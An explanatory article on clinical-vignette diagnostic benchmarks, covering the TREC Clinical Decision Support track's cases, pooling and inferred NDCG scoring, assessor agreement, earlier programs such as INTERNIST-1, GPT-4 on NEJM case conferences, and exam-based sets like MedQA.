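# Diagnostic Benchmarks Built from Clinical Vignettes: TREC Clinical Decision Support and the Scoring of Language Models

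## What a diagnostic vignette test is and where it came from

A clinical vignette is a short written account of a real or invented patient, used as a test item. The test-taker reads it and tries to diagnose the patient. Medical teachers have long set such cases for students, and researchers have set them for computer programs since the 1950s. Vignettes are now one of the main ways to measure the medical ability of language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets them answer questions in ordinary prose.

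Doctors with a puzzling patient usually draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, with the most likely at the top. A test compares that list with a reference diagnosis, the one counted as correct. The reference diagnosis may come from an autopsy, a laboratory result, or, if the case is invented, the person who wrote it. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare one program's results with another's.

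### A patient with a tender calf

Topic 5 of the 2014 Clinical Decision Support track is a good case to examine. The track was a shared exercise for literature-search programs at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. TREC calls each test query a "topic". Roberts, Simpson and colleagues (2015) give the case in full in *State-of-the-art in biomedical literature retrieval for clinical cases*.

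A 56-year-old woman comes to the emergency department short of breath and feeling generally unwell, 20 days after surgery to remove her left breast. She has spent the past two weeks in bed. Her upper left chest and right calf are tender. The surgical wound is not bleeding and shows no sign of infection. Her breath sounds are faint on both sides, especially at the base of the right lung. A blood test shows a raised level of D-dimer.

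These findings suggest pulmonary embolism. The Merck Manual case *Chest Pain in a 49-yr-old Woman* describes this as a blockage of one or more lung arteries by clots that formed elsewhere, typically in the large veins of the legs or pelvis. Leg muscles normally help push blood back to the heart, so two weeks in bed slows the flow, and major surgery makes blood clot more readily. A clot in a leg vein would explain the sore calf. If part of it broke loose, it would travel through the heart and lodge in the lung, making the woman breathless. D-dimer is a fragment that appears in the blood when the body breaks down a clot.

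These findings don't prove a pulmonary embolism. Its symptoms are nonspecific, and D-dimer also rises after an operation without any dangerous clot. Faint breath sounds at the base of a lung would also fit pneumonia, fluid around the lung, or a lung that has not fully expanded after weeks of lying down. An emergency doctor might first use Wells' criteria, a bedside checklist from 1998 that *Developing an Evidence-Based Framework for Grading and Assessment of Predictive Tools* (2019) describes as a way to estimate the risk without a scan. A CT scan of the lung arteries would then usually settle the diagnosis, but the vignette ends before any scan.

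So pulmonary embolism is an interpretation of the case, since the organisers ran the track without an answer key. One of the doctors who had created the topics later produced a list of answers, NIST's *Retro-fitted 'answers' for the topics as produced by one physician* (2015), but it comes with a warning that it is incomplete and may contain errors.

Another case, The Hospitalist's *A 51-year-old woman with dyspnea*, shows how much the reading of topic 5 depends on a few words. Like the patient in topic 5, this woman is breathless and recently had a cramp in her right calf, but she reports no surgery or period of immobility. Without the operation and the bed rest, a clot in the lung would still be possible in topic 5, but much less obvious.

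### The parts of a test

Topic 5 also shows that, besides a patient, a test needs a case text, a question, a reference diagnosis, a scoring rule and a grader, and somebody has to choose each one.

Physicians at the US National Library of Medicine wrote the TREC cases and chose what to include. Topic 5 gives no pulse, temperature or oxygen level, which an emergency department would measure within minutes. It also doesn't mention cancer, which is the usual reason for removing a breast and makes clots more likely, though a reader with medical training will probably infer it. The organisers also published a shorter summary of each case and treated the two versions as equivalent, but the summary of topic 5 leaves out the two weeks in bed, one of the better clues to the diagnosis.

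TREC attached one of three generic questions to every case, and for this one it was "What is the patient's diagnosis?" TREC could also have used the same text with the question about which tests the patient should receive, where the best answer would have been a scan, or the question about how to treat her, where it would have been drugs that stop blood from clotting.

If someone turned topic 5 into a conventional test with "pulmonary embolism" as the reference diagnosis, they would have to decide whether a complete answer must also name the clot the woman probably has in her calf. They would also have to choose a scoring rule. A program that lists pneumonia first, pulmonary embolism second and heart failure third would fail the case if only the top diagnosis counts, but pass if a correct diagnosis anywhere in the first three earns credit.

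The grader is the person or program that applies the rule. "Blood clot in the lung" is plainly a match, but two careful graders could disagree about "venous thromboembolism", a term that covers clots in the legs and in the lungs. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because grading them only requires comparing letters. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a question in the style of the US medical licensing exam about a 35-year-old woman with double vision and an eyelid that droops further as she looks upwards. The marked answer, out of five diagnoses, is myasthenia gravis, a disease in which nerve signals fail to reach the muscles properly. However, the right answer is already on the page, so a blind guess has a 20 percent chance of being correct.

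TREC left out one of the five parts, the reference diagnosis, because the programs returned articles instead of naming a disease. The organisers told the physicians who graded those articles not to look for a single correct answer.

### The clinicopathological conference

Most of the other tests in this field descend, directly or indirectly, from a teaching exercise at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. In 1898 Walter Cannon, then a student at Harvard Medical School, argued for replacing four-hour lectures with something more practical. He modeled his proposal on law school, where a roommate was learning from cases, according to Mass General's *History of the MGH Case Records*. The physician Richard Cabot took up the idea. From 1910, Cabot and the pathologist James Homer Wright held a clinicopathological conference (CPC) every Thursday at noon, according to the hospital's Russell Museum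 (2025). An expert worked through the history of a patient who had died, took questions from the audience and committed to a diagnosis before hearing the autopsy result.

In 1915 Cabot began mailing the cases, four a week, to about 800 subscribers. In October 1923 they became a regular series in the journal that is now the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), although the hospital's history gives 1924. More than 7,000 have appeared since.

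People who build diagnostic programs had good reasons to like this material. The cases are hard, the account of the patient stops at a definite point, and the answer rests on firmer evidence than the expert's opinion. At first that evidence was the autopsy; later it was more often a biopsy, a culture or a genetic test. Programs can also be compared with the experts, whose errors were published along with their successes. When a student once asked about rheumatic pneumonia, Cabot replied, "That's a good idea: I never thought of it," and the student was right. In 1978 the NEJM published a wrong diagnosis by its own editor, Arnold Relman.

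But the conference was meant to teach, and its editors cared least about the part that is scored, the correct diagnosis. Benjamin Castleman, who co-edited a collection of the cases in 1960, thought it "less important to pinpoint the correct diagnosis" than to give a logical and instructive analysis. The cases also differ from ordinary practice. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark called CPC-Bench built from the whole series, describes them as real but heavily curated and dense with information. In some cases since 2002, the expert knows the diagnosis in advance and discusses treatment, so anyone who tests a program on recent conferences has to remove those cases first.

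### Programs before language models

The best-known early test on these cases is that of INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program that covered all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes over 500 disease profiles and some 3,550 possible findings, the product of 15 person-years of work. For each finding in a profile, the builders estimated how strongly it pointed to the disease and how often patients with the disease had it. The program added points to a disease for every finding the disease explained. It subtracted points for expected findings that the patient lacked and for findings that the disease left unexplained. The program chose a disease once it led its nearest competitor by 90 points. Otherwise it requested more findings, and if those did not help, it printed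 the unresolved list in order of score.

The test used conferences from 1969. A user entered only what the expert on stage had known before the pathologist spoke, using the program's own vocabulary. One sample case required fifty findings that were present and fifteen that were absent, all in a single list with no chronological order because the program could not represent time. The program had to name every major disease each patient had, a total of 43 across the 19 cases. A diagnosis counted only if the program settled on it or put it at the top of an unresolved list.

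By that rule, INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, while the hospital's own doctors had found 28 and the conference experts 35. The result was remarkable for its time, but the choice of cases somewhat favored the program. The team had reviewed 42 conferences and kept only those whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base. This was reasonable, since the program could not name a disease it did not contain, but the cases were not screened in the same way for the doctors. Miller and colleagues thought that conference cases should not be used to validate a program for clinical use, and that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for such use.

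Twelve years later, commercial programs were on sale, and *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared four of them: DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians wrote 105 difficult case summaries based on actual patients, instead of using published conferences. Each program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each case. The proportion of cases with a correct diagnosis ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across the programs.

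Berner and colleagues also assessed the rest of each program's list, which a count of correct diagnoses does not measure. On average, only 19 to 37 percent of the diagnoses a program offered were relevant to the case, and the programs proposed fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had missed and accepted as relevant once they saw them. In an accompanying NEJM editorial, Kassirer (1994) gave the programs a C, a grade included in the full title of *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*.

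The TREC track, which ran from 2014 to 2016, came out of research on search engines and set a different task, in which a program received a case such as topic 5 and had to rank medical articles by how useful they would be to the doctor in charge. The organisers would have preferred real medical records, but they used short case reports because, as NIST's *Overview* of the track explains, they had no anonymised collection that researchers could reuse.

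### GPT-4 and the conferences

Researchers returned to the Boston cases to test language models. In *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) started with the 80 conferences that the NEJM published in 2021 and 2022. They dropped four that were not diagnostic puzzles and six that were too long for the model. For each of the remaining 70, they gave GPT-4 the text up to the expert's response and asked for a differential diagnosis ranked by probability.

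GPT-4's first diagnosis was correct in 27 of the 70 cases (39 percent), and its full list, which averaged nine diagnoses, included the correct one in 45 (64 percent). Two of the three authors also graded every list from 0 (nothing on the list is close) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is present), and the mean score was 4.2. The two graders gave the same score in 46 of the 70 cases, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and the third author settled the rest.

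Kanjee and colleagues were measured about GPT-4's 64 percent, and pointed to a 2022 study in which two older diagnostic programs had found the right answer in 58 to 68 percent of NEJM conference cases. That study used a cruder measure, useful or not useful, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they hardly suggest that GPT-4 was much more accurate. The clearer advance was that GPT-4 could read the case as the journal had printed it. INTERNIST-1 and the four programs of 1994 needed a person to pick out the findings and translate them into a fixed vocabulary, and that person arguably did some of the diagnostic work.

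## How TREC Clinical Decision Support posed patient cases and scored the results

The search programs in the TREC track also worked from cases in ordinary prose, nine years before researchers tried GPT-4 on the Boston conferences. They didn't have to understand the cases, and many simply looked for medical articles that shared words with the patient's story. Doctors then graded the articles the programs found. The track came close to testing diagnosis without requiring programs to diagnose anyone, so anyone using its results has to work out how well they measure diagnostic ability.

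### Writing the cases

In 2014 the physicians at the National Library of Medicine wrote 30 topics, ten each on diagnosis, tests and treatment. They chose these three types of question because, according to Roberts and colleagues, they account for 58 percent of the clinical questions primary care doctors ask. The full version of each case, called the "description", imitates how a doctor hands over a patient at the end of a shift or presents one on a teaching round. The "summary" gives the main points in a sentence or two.

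Some descriptions include irrelevant details, as real records do. Topic 23 is about a 63-year-old heavy smoker who is coughing up phlegm and struggling to breathe. The description also mentions his mild psoriasis and a family history of early dementia, which the summary leaves out. A doctor would ignore both facts, but a program that counts matching words might return articles about dementia.

The writers kept direct answers out of the cases, but some cases make the answer much easier to infer than others. Topics 22 and 23 both ask about treatment. Topic 22 describes a 15-year-old girl with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and an ultrasound showing a badly swollen appendix makes the diagnosis obvious. The smoker in topic 23 probably has a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A program has to infer that from his smoking, his barrel-shaped chest and the over-inflated lungs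 on his X-ray before it can search for treatments by the name of the disease.

Roberts and colleagues show how the physicians created topic 19, a test topic, starting from notes on two patients in MIMIC-II, a database of anonymised intensive-care records. Both patients had lost weight and had trouble swallowing. One was a 62-year-old woman who had recently lost 40 pounds and had diabetes, lung disease, hepatitis C and several other conditions. The other was a 59-year-old African American man. An X-ray taken as he swallowed barium had shown a pinpoint narrowing at the lower end of his esophagus, and stretching the narrowing had not helped much.

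The physicians combined these two people into a single invented patient, a 52-year-old African American man who has smoked and drunk heavily. Over several months he has had trouble swallowing meat, then other solid food, then soft food and finally liquids. He can point to where the food sticks, at the lower end of his breastbone, and he has lost 25 pounds. The physicians left out the woman's long list of illnesses and the man's X-ray result. The smoking and drinking do not appear in the published extracts from either record.

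The invented patient is much easier to diagnose than the real ones. Trouble swallowing that progresses from solids to liquids is the textbook sign of a slowly narrowing esophagus, and together with the smoking, drinking and weight loss, it points strongly to esophageal cancer. The real man did have cancer, which doctors found by taking a biopsy of the narrowed area. But the woman's scans and endoscopy showed several abnormalities and no clear explanation for her symptoms. A track built on her record would have been a harder and probably more realistic test.

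The summary of topic 19 replaces the sequence from meat to liquids with "progressive dysphagia", which means the same thing to a doctor. A description gives a search program more words to search with, but the program has to identify which of them matter, so it isn't obvious which version works better. Of the six teams that tried both in 2014, three did better with the summaries, two did better with the descriptions, and one had results that depended on the measure.

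### Choosing which articles to grade

The programs searched a snapshot of the open access section of PubMed Central, a free online archive, taken on January 21, 2014. It contained 733,138 articles. For each topic, a program returned up to 1,000 articles, with the most useful first. TREC calls a set of these lists, one per topic, a "run", and the guidelines from TREC (2014) allowed each group up to five. Twenty-six groups submitted 105 runs, but the organisers counted only 102 because one group had submitted eight.

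Together the runs returned 691,288 different topic-article pairs. The organisers estimated that a doctor would need about a minute to grade each pair, so grading them all would have taken more than 11,000 hours. They cut the number to 37,949 by pooling, a standard method at TREC. For each topic they merged the lists from all the runs and kept every article that any run had ranked in its first 20. From the remaining articles that any run had ranked between 21 and 100, they drew a random 20 percent. Nobody graded articles that no run had ranked in its first 100. The organisers still expected grading to take a doctor an average of 21 hours per topic.

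This was fair to the 102 runs, because each contributed its own top 20 to the pool. It is less fair to later programs, because the scoring counts any article without a grade as useless, even an excellent one that every 2014 program missed.

The collection also limited what any program could find, because open access journals had fewer of the systematic reviews and meta-analyses that doctors most value. Many of those are behind paywalls. The organisers accepted this limit so that teams without access to a hospital library could take part.

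### What the assessors looked for

The assessors were physicians studying or working in medical informatics, many of them at Oregon Health & Science University. An article counted only if it contained something important to the type of question and applied to the patient in the case. For example, a paper on the best dose of a blood thinner should not count for topic 5, the breathless woman with the tender calf, because that topic asks for a diagnosis.

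The assessors gave each article one of three grades. An article got a 2, "definitely relevant", if it suggested a diagnosis, a set of possible diagnoses, a test or a treatment that seemed reasonable to the assessor given the facts of the case. It got a 0 if it suggested something that obviously didn't fit the patient, or didn't describe a medical condition at all. It got a 1 if it fell in between, such as an article about a disease that might well have fit the patient if the case had included a little more information. The guidelines for participants described a 1 somewhat differently, as the grade for an article that is not much use alone but might help as part of a wider reading of the literature.

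Since the assessors were not looking for a single correct answer, articles about different diseases could earn a 2 for the same topic. For topic 5, an article about pulmonary embolism after surgery would presumably earn a 2, and so could one about pneumonia after surgery, if the assessor thought pneumonia was a reasonable suspicion. This suits a doctor who is reading before the scan, when more than one diagnosis is still possible. A grade of 2 therefore means only that a doctor found the article's suggestion plausible, whether or not it was right.

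### Turning the grades into a score

The track's main measure was a form of normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. An article contributes its grade to the score, but the contribution shrinks as the article moves down the list, because a busy doctor is less likely to get that far. In its simplest form the calculation starts with

DCG = g₁ / log₂(2) + g₂ / log₂(3) + g₃ / log₂(4) + …

where g₁ is the grade of the article in first place, g₂ the grade of the article in second place, and so on. The article in first place keeps its full grade, because log₂(2) is 1. For second place the divisor is about 1.58, for third place it is 2, and by tenth place it is almost 3.5.

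The DCG depends on how many good articles exist for the topic, so it is hard to interpret alone. NDCG is the DCG divided by the highest DCG any list could achieve, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the collection holds only three useful articles for a topic, two graded 2 and one graded 1. A program's first three articles have grades of 2, 0 and 1, so its DCG is 2/1 + 0/1.58 + 1/2, or 2.5. The ideal list would have grades of 2, 2 and 1, for a DCG of 2/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2, or 3.76. The program's NDCG is 2.5/3.76, or 0.66, so it loses about a third of the available score by putting a useless article in second place.

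Another version replaces each grade g with 2^g − 1, the formula given in *Evaluating the performance of drug-repurposing technologies*. A definitely relevant article then counts three times as much as a possibly relevant one, instead of twice as much. In the example, this lowers the score only from 0.66 to 0.65.

TREC could not calculate NDCG exactly, because most of the articles in the lists had no grade. It instead used *inferred* NDCG (infNDCG), which estimates the score from the graded sample. Suppose the runs placed 1,000 further articles between ranks 21 and 100 for one topic, and the assessor graded a random 200 of them and found ten relevant. The best estimate is that about 50 of the 1,000 are relevant, so each relevant article in the sample counts as about five, both in estimating what a program found and in estimating what the ideal list would contain. A run's final score is its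 average over the 30 topics.

The organisers also reported precision at ten, the share of a program's first ten articles that were relevant. This measure is cruder because it treats grades 1 and 2 alike and ignores everything after tenth place, but it is much easier to picture.

### Two doctors and topic 5

The organisers gave eight of the 30 topics to two assessors each, to find out how much the grades depended on the assessor. Agreement was worst on topic 5, where one assessor was much more generous than the other, as these counts show. The counts combine grades 1 and 2 as "relevant".

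| | Strict assessor: relevant | Strict assessor: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous assessor: relevant** | 14 | 119 |
| **Generous assessor: not relevant** | 1 | 1,369 |

The two assessors agreed on 1,383 of the 1,503 articles, or 92.0 percent. This sounds excellent, but nearly all of the articles were irrelevant, so two people who were hardly reading could also have agreed most of the time. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

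kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement for topic 5 is how often the two assessors would have agreed if each had given the same number of each grade, but at random. The generous assessor rejected 1,370 of the 1,503 articles (91.2 percent) and the strict one rejected 1,488 (99.0 percent). By chance, they would both have rejected the same article 90.2 percent of the time and both accepted it about 0.1 percent of the time, for a total of 90.3 percent. Their observed agreement was 92.0 percent, so kappa is (0.920 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903), or 0.17, which is very low.

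The counts are a little more encouraging than the kappa. Of the 15 articles that the strict assessor accepted, the generous one accepted 14. The assessors seem to have largely agreed on which articles were best but differed widely on how good an article had to be. Topic 12, about a tired young woman with thinning hair and a lump in her neck, shows the same pattern. One assessor accepted 622 articles, and the other accepted 131, including 114 that the first had also accepted.

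Kappa was 0.44 when the counts from all eight topics were pooled, and ranged from 0.17 to 0.71 on individual topics. Roberts and colleagues note that the pooled value is normal for medical search, where most earlier studies had found values between 0.37 and 0.59. Still, the same list of articles for topic 5 could score well with the generous assessor's grades and badly with the strict one's.

### The results in 2014

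The best run of 2014, from Seoul National University, had an infNDCG of 0.267. A team from Lisbon came second with 0.263 and had the best precision at ten, 0.39, so on average about four of its first ten articles were relevant. Johns Hopkins University came third by infNDCG and first by the other two measures the organisers used.

These three teams used little of the medical knowledge available to them. They searched with the text itself, without a program to pick out the medical concepts in a case or a medical dictionary to add related terms. They improved the search with a general technique called pseudo-relevance feedback. The program runs one search, treats the top-ranked articles as relevant, and adds terms that are common in them to the query, usually with less weight than the original words. It then searches again.

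Feedback can add the diagnosis to the query. A first search for topic 5, using words such as "mastectomy", "calf tenderness" and "D-dimer", would probably find several articles that mention pulmonary embolism. The program would then add "embolism" to its query without using any information about what an embolism is or comparing it with other explanations.

Many other teams used the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a very large collection of medical terms that links different names for the same thing. These links can help a search for "high blood pressure" find an article that only uses the word "hypertension". But the software that finds UMLS terms in a text also finds many that aren't really there, and each mistake adds irrelevant words to the search. Still, at the University of Delaware, all three runs that used UMLS concepts clearly beat the team's two runs that used plain words.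 Roberts and colleagues suspected that medical resources would help more once teams had graded topics to practise on, which nobody had in the first year.

None of the top four systems made special use of the patient's age or sex, or of negation, as when topic 5 mentions that the wound shows *no* sign of infection. A doctor who ignored these details would be dangerous, so the fact that systems could do so and still rank at the top is probably the clearest sign of how little clinical reasoning the task required at this level of performance.

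Medical expertise did not guarantee a high score either. An expert at the University of California, Los Angeles, adjusted the queries by hand, and the resulting run would have ranked first by precision at ten and second by infNDCG. A run produced the same way by an expert at the Chinese University of Hong Kong would only have reached the median. The organisers left both runs out of the main comparison, which covered automatic runs.

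The order of the teams is weak evidence of which systems were better. The top run's average infNDCG was almost 40 percent higher than that of the system in 12th place, but the difference was not statistically significant. The organisers used a paired t test, which compares the average difference between two runs with how much that difference varies from topic to topic. The variation was very large, since a program could be among the best on one topic and among the worst on the next. With only 30 topics, the test could not reliably distinguish a better system from one that happened to suit the topics chosen.

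Scores also seem to have depended on the type of question. The typical score was about 0.17 for both diagnosis and treatment topics but 0.11 for test topics, perhaps because fewer articles discuss how well a test works. With only ten topics of each type, the difference could also be due to the particular cases the physicians wrote.

In absolute terms, the programs were not very good. One assessor complained that for about a third of the articles "one wouldn't even need to be a physician" to see they were no help. Some articles were about veterinary medicine or the history of medicine, and others were about children when the patient was the mother. Roberts and colleagues thought the technology was most likely not yet good enough to support doctors' decisions.

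### Supplying the diagnosis in 2015

In 2015 the organisers wrote 30 new topics, kept the same collection of articles and added a second task. Task A was the same as the year before. Task B used the same cases but included a diagnosis for the 20 test and treatment topics. TREC (2015) gives the example of a 21-year-old woman with painful joints, hair loss, a rash across her nose and cheeks, and antibodies against her own DNA, for whom the added diagnosis is "lupus". The organisers published the diagnoses only after the Task A deadline so that nobody could use them in Task A, and they warned that some cases could have more than one diagnosis.

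The ten diagnosis topics stayed the same because adding the diagnosis would have given away the answer. In the other topics, Roberts, Simpson and colleagues (2015), in *Overview of the TREC 2015 Clinical Decision Support Track*, expected the diagnosis to give the program new information if the case did not already contain it, and otherwise to show which of the many words in the case was the important one.

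Task B supplied the diagnosis for the 20 test and treatment topics, which helped a great deal. *LIMSI @ 2015 Clinical Decision Support Track* (D'hondt, Grau and Zweigenbaum, 2015) reports that LIMSI, a French computer science laboratory, raised its best infNDCG from 0.25 in Task A to 0.35 in Task B. If its scores on the ten diagnosis topics stayed the same, the other 20 must have gained 0.15 on average. *CBNU at TREC 2015 Clinical Decision Support Track* (Jo, Lee and Seol, 2015) reports a rise from 0.233 to 0.303.

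The stronger teams' scores show a similar gap between Task A and Task B. In Task A, the run described in Ben Abacha and Khelifi's *LIST at TREC 2015 Clinical Decision Support Track* (2015) came second of 92 with 0.289. In Task B, TREC's *Clinical Decision Support Track results* lists a run from East China Normal University at 0.382 and one from Vienna University of Technology at 0.362. The Chinese team's method was not especially medical. According to NIST's *Runs*, the program combined three standard word-matching formulas, added the diagnosis to the query and expanded the query using Google.

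A later experiment on the Task B topics suggests that the diagnosis was worth more to a search engine than the rest of the case. *A2A*, which presents a platform for research on medical literature search, compares three kinds of query, all run on the same system. With only the case summary, the infNDCG was 0.146. With the diagnosis and the type of question in place of the summary, it was 0.308. With everything together it was 0.173, so putting the patient back into the query wiped out most of the gain. (For the diagnosis topics, all three used the summary.)

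The patient's age, history and test results would help a doctor, but the search engine did better without them because it had no good way to tell which words mattered. It gave "lupus" too little weight among the words about joints and rashes. The gap between Task A and Task B therefore reflects both the difficulty of diagnosis and the difficulty of writing a good query, which remains even when the diagnosis is plain, and the scores do not separate the two.

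### Real hospital notes in 2016

In its last year the track replaced the invented cases with real ones. TREC (2016) took admission notes from MIMIC-III, the successor to the database behind topic 19, and used the history of the present illness from each note. Doctors and nurses had written these notes about intensive-care patients in the first hours of a hospital stay, for colleagues who knew the same shorthand. The note about the woman behind topic 19 uses similar shorthand, such as "h/o IVDU" (history of intravenous drug use), which an article on the subject may never contain. NIST gives this terse, heavily abbreviated language as the reason for the change.

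Each topic now came in three versions: the original note, a description in plainer language and a short summary. The organisers also updated the collection, which grew to 1.25 million articles. To stop teams from avoiding the notes, the organisers allowed each group at most three runs that used only the easier versions.

Many programs scored much lower on the notes than on the summaries. TREC's *Clinical Decision Support Track results* list a Fudan University run on the summaries with an infNDCG of 0.282 and one on the notes with 0.138, though the two runs may also have differed in method. Kish, Walsh and colleagues (2016) report in *Siena's Clinical Decision Assistant with Machine Learning* that a team of undergraduates at Siena College in New York had a best precision at ten of 0.28 with the summaries and 0.16 with the notes.

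But the notes also contained more information, and at least one team used it. Greuter, Junker and colleagues (2016), in *ETH Zurich at TREC Clinical Decision Support 2016*, got better results from the raw notes than from the descriptions people had written. Their program added related terms, accounted for negation, and then reordered the articles to suit the type of question.

The change of style may also have hurt programs trained on earlier years. Chen, Moosavinasab and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Machine Learning Method to Rank PubMed Central Articles For Clinical Relevancy*, trained a program on the graded articles from 2014 and tested it on the 30 topics from 2015. Its precision at ten was 0.59, compared with 0.19 for an ordinary search engine and 0.47 for what the Siena team gives as the best official result in Task A. They then trained it on both years and tested it on the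 2016 topics, where it did no better than the ordinary search engine. Chen's team attributed this to the new form of the topics.

### Programs that guessed the diagnosis first

If a diagnosis is so useful in a query, a program might get better results by guessing one when none is supplied. Two teams tried this in 2014 for the test and treatment topics. LIMSI's program looked up the patient's symptoms in a table of symptoms and diseases and in a database of rare diseases, then added the likely diseases to its query. This improved LIMSI's results substantially, but they had been so poor that the laboratory still finished 24th out of 26.

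The other team, from the electronics company Philips, returned in 2015 with a system that used neural networks to infer the diagnosis. In *Using Neural Embeddings for Diagnostic Inferencing in Clinical Question Answering*, Hasan, Ling and colleagues (2015) found that it did well on most of the test and treatment topics for which the organisers had supplied the diagnosis. It did worse on the diagnosis topics, where it had to infer the diagnosis itself. They concluded that this inference may be the most important part of such a system. They may be right, but the comparison can't establish this because the two groups of topics involved different patients and different questions.

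*Concept based Information Retrieval for Clinical Case Summaries* (Stöber, Heale and colleagues, 2015) provides somewhat better evidence because it compares several methods on the same cases. In one run, clinicians read each case and added a diagnosis by hand. In others, the program took its diagnosis from a Google search of health websites. The clinicians' run did best overall, though the Google searches produced similar diagnoses. The team's runs differed significantly on two of the four measures in Task A, but on none in Task B, where the official diagnosis was available to all of them.

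In *Query Expansion with Automatically Predicted Diagnosis*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2016) used software to find the medical terms in a case, predicted the diagnosis with the help of Wikipedia and added it to the query. Their automatic runs ranked second among those that used the descriptions. The Philips team's system that year was more elaborate. *Clinical Question Answering using Key-Value Memory Networks and Knowledge Graph* (Hasan, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how it inferred diagnoses either from a hand-checked knowledge graph of medical facts or with a neural network that could look up information in a stored memory. The knowledge graph worked better with the short summaries, and the neural network worked better with the notes and descriptions. But the system beat the median on only 40 percent of the topics.

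The official results don't show how often these guesses were correct, because TREC graded only the articles. A wrong guess might have improved a score. If a program mistook a patient's pulmonary embolism for a clot in the leg, it would still find many of the right articles.

### What the scores leave out about diagnosis

The best precision at ten in 2014 was 0.39, which means that doctors found about four of the program's top ten articles relevant, averaged over 30 topics. This is not a rate of correct diagnoses, and 20 of the topics did not ask for a diagnosis.

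Even on the diagnosis topics, a program's list of articles is a poor guide to what diagnosis, if any, it would have made. In topic 5, one program might infer a pulmonary embolism from the woman's operation, bed rest and sore calf, while another might match the word "D-dimer". If they return the same articles, they get the same score. A program that identified the correct diagnosis could also score badly if it returned articles about how clots form in mice.

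The scores also don't measure whether a list covers the possibilities that matter. Suppose an assessor accepts pneumonia as a reasonable suspicion for topic 5. A program could then fill its first ten places with good articles on pneumonia and have a perfect precision at ten without mentioning the condition most likely to kill the patient. Leaving that condition out of a differential diagnosis would be a serious failure. The order of the articles doesn't rank diseases by likelihood either, because an article on a less likely disease can come first for being thorough and well written.

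The track was designed to test literature search, so these are faults only if someone uses the scores as evidence that a program can diagnose.

### Adding the missing diagnoses

The track ended in 2016, and a new one on precision medicine replaced it. The 90 topics remain available, and with a reference diagnosis for each, they could be used to test diagnosis directly. Language models could take such a test by naming a diagnosis, which the search programs never had to do. However, reference diagnoses are hard to find. For 2014, one of the topic writers later produced a list of answers and warned that it might contain errors. For 2015, the official diagnoses from Task B cover only the test and treatment topics, not the ten cases that asked for a diagnosis. Some of the treatment cases, such as the girl with the swollen appendix, would also be very easy diagnostic questions.

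Eickhoff, Gmehlin and colleagues (2019), in *DC3*, give the lack of diagnoses as one reason for building a new collection. They took 31 difficult Massachusetts General Hospital cases that the NEJM had published with confirmed diagnoses between 2013 and 2018, and used them for both a search task like TREC's and a direct test of diagnosis.

For the search task, a rule replaced the assessors. An article counts as relevant if its title or abstract mentions any of the patient's final diagnoses, and software applied this rule to all 27 million entries in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The rule removes disagreement between assessors and the need for pooling. It also ties the score to the correct diagnosis, which TREC had deliberately avoided doing. Three search methods had NDCG scores of 0.37, 0.41 and 0.42.

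The rule has an odd effect on patients with several diagnoses. One of the 31 patients had a rare amoebic brain infection, but the final diagnosis also lists narrowed heart arteries, a kidney cancer and old sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, so 219,540 articles count as relevant to this case. A program could score very well on it by returning papers about heart disease and none about the amoeba. Eickhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cannot replace expert judgment.

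In the direct test, a program had to choose the diagnosis from a fixed list of the diseases that appear most often in PubMed. Eickhoff and colleagues trained three simple programs on research abstracts and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a program misses a correct diagnosis or gives a wrong one. The best program scored 0.17 with 500 diseases to choose from and 0.07 with 2,000. F1 and NDCG are different scales, so these results can't be compared directly with the search scores. Still, simple methods could find articles that mentioned a patient's disease, while programs of the same period did very poorly when they had to name it.

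## How patient cases become test questions for language models

The 31 conference cases that Eickhoff and colleagues collected needed little preparation, because the doctors who wrote them had already avoided giving away the diagnosis. But 31 cases are too few to tell two good programs apart. The NEJM also owns the text, so the team could publish only a script that downloads it. Language models can work through thousands of cases, so the people who test them have turned to larger sources, including licensing exams, published case reports, the Boston conferences in bulk, computer-generated patients and hospital records. The way each source is turned into questions determines much of what a score means.

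### Exam questions

Exams are the easiest source, because the questions and answers already exist. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presented MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The American part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. They come from real exams and free online mock tests. To comply with fair-use law, the team shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each American question, leaving four.

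One question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend, but had unprotected sex once on a recent trip to Cancún. His urine contains white blood cells, but no bacteria grow from it in the laboratory. He also has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. The options are lupus and the microbes that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis. The correct answer is chlamydia.

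The writer of this question has already done much of the doctor's work. A real patient might not mention Cancún until asked, and a doctor would have to think of ordering the urine tests. The diabetes and the mother's arthritis are probably decoys rather than irrelevant details, since lupus, like rheumatoid arthritis, is an autoimmune disease.

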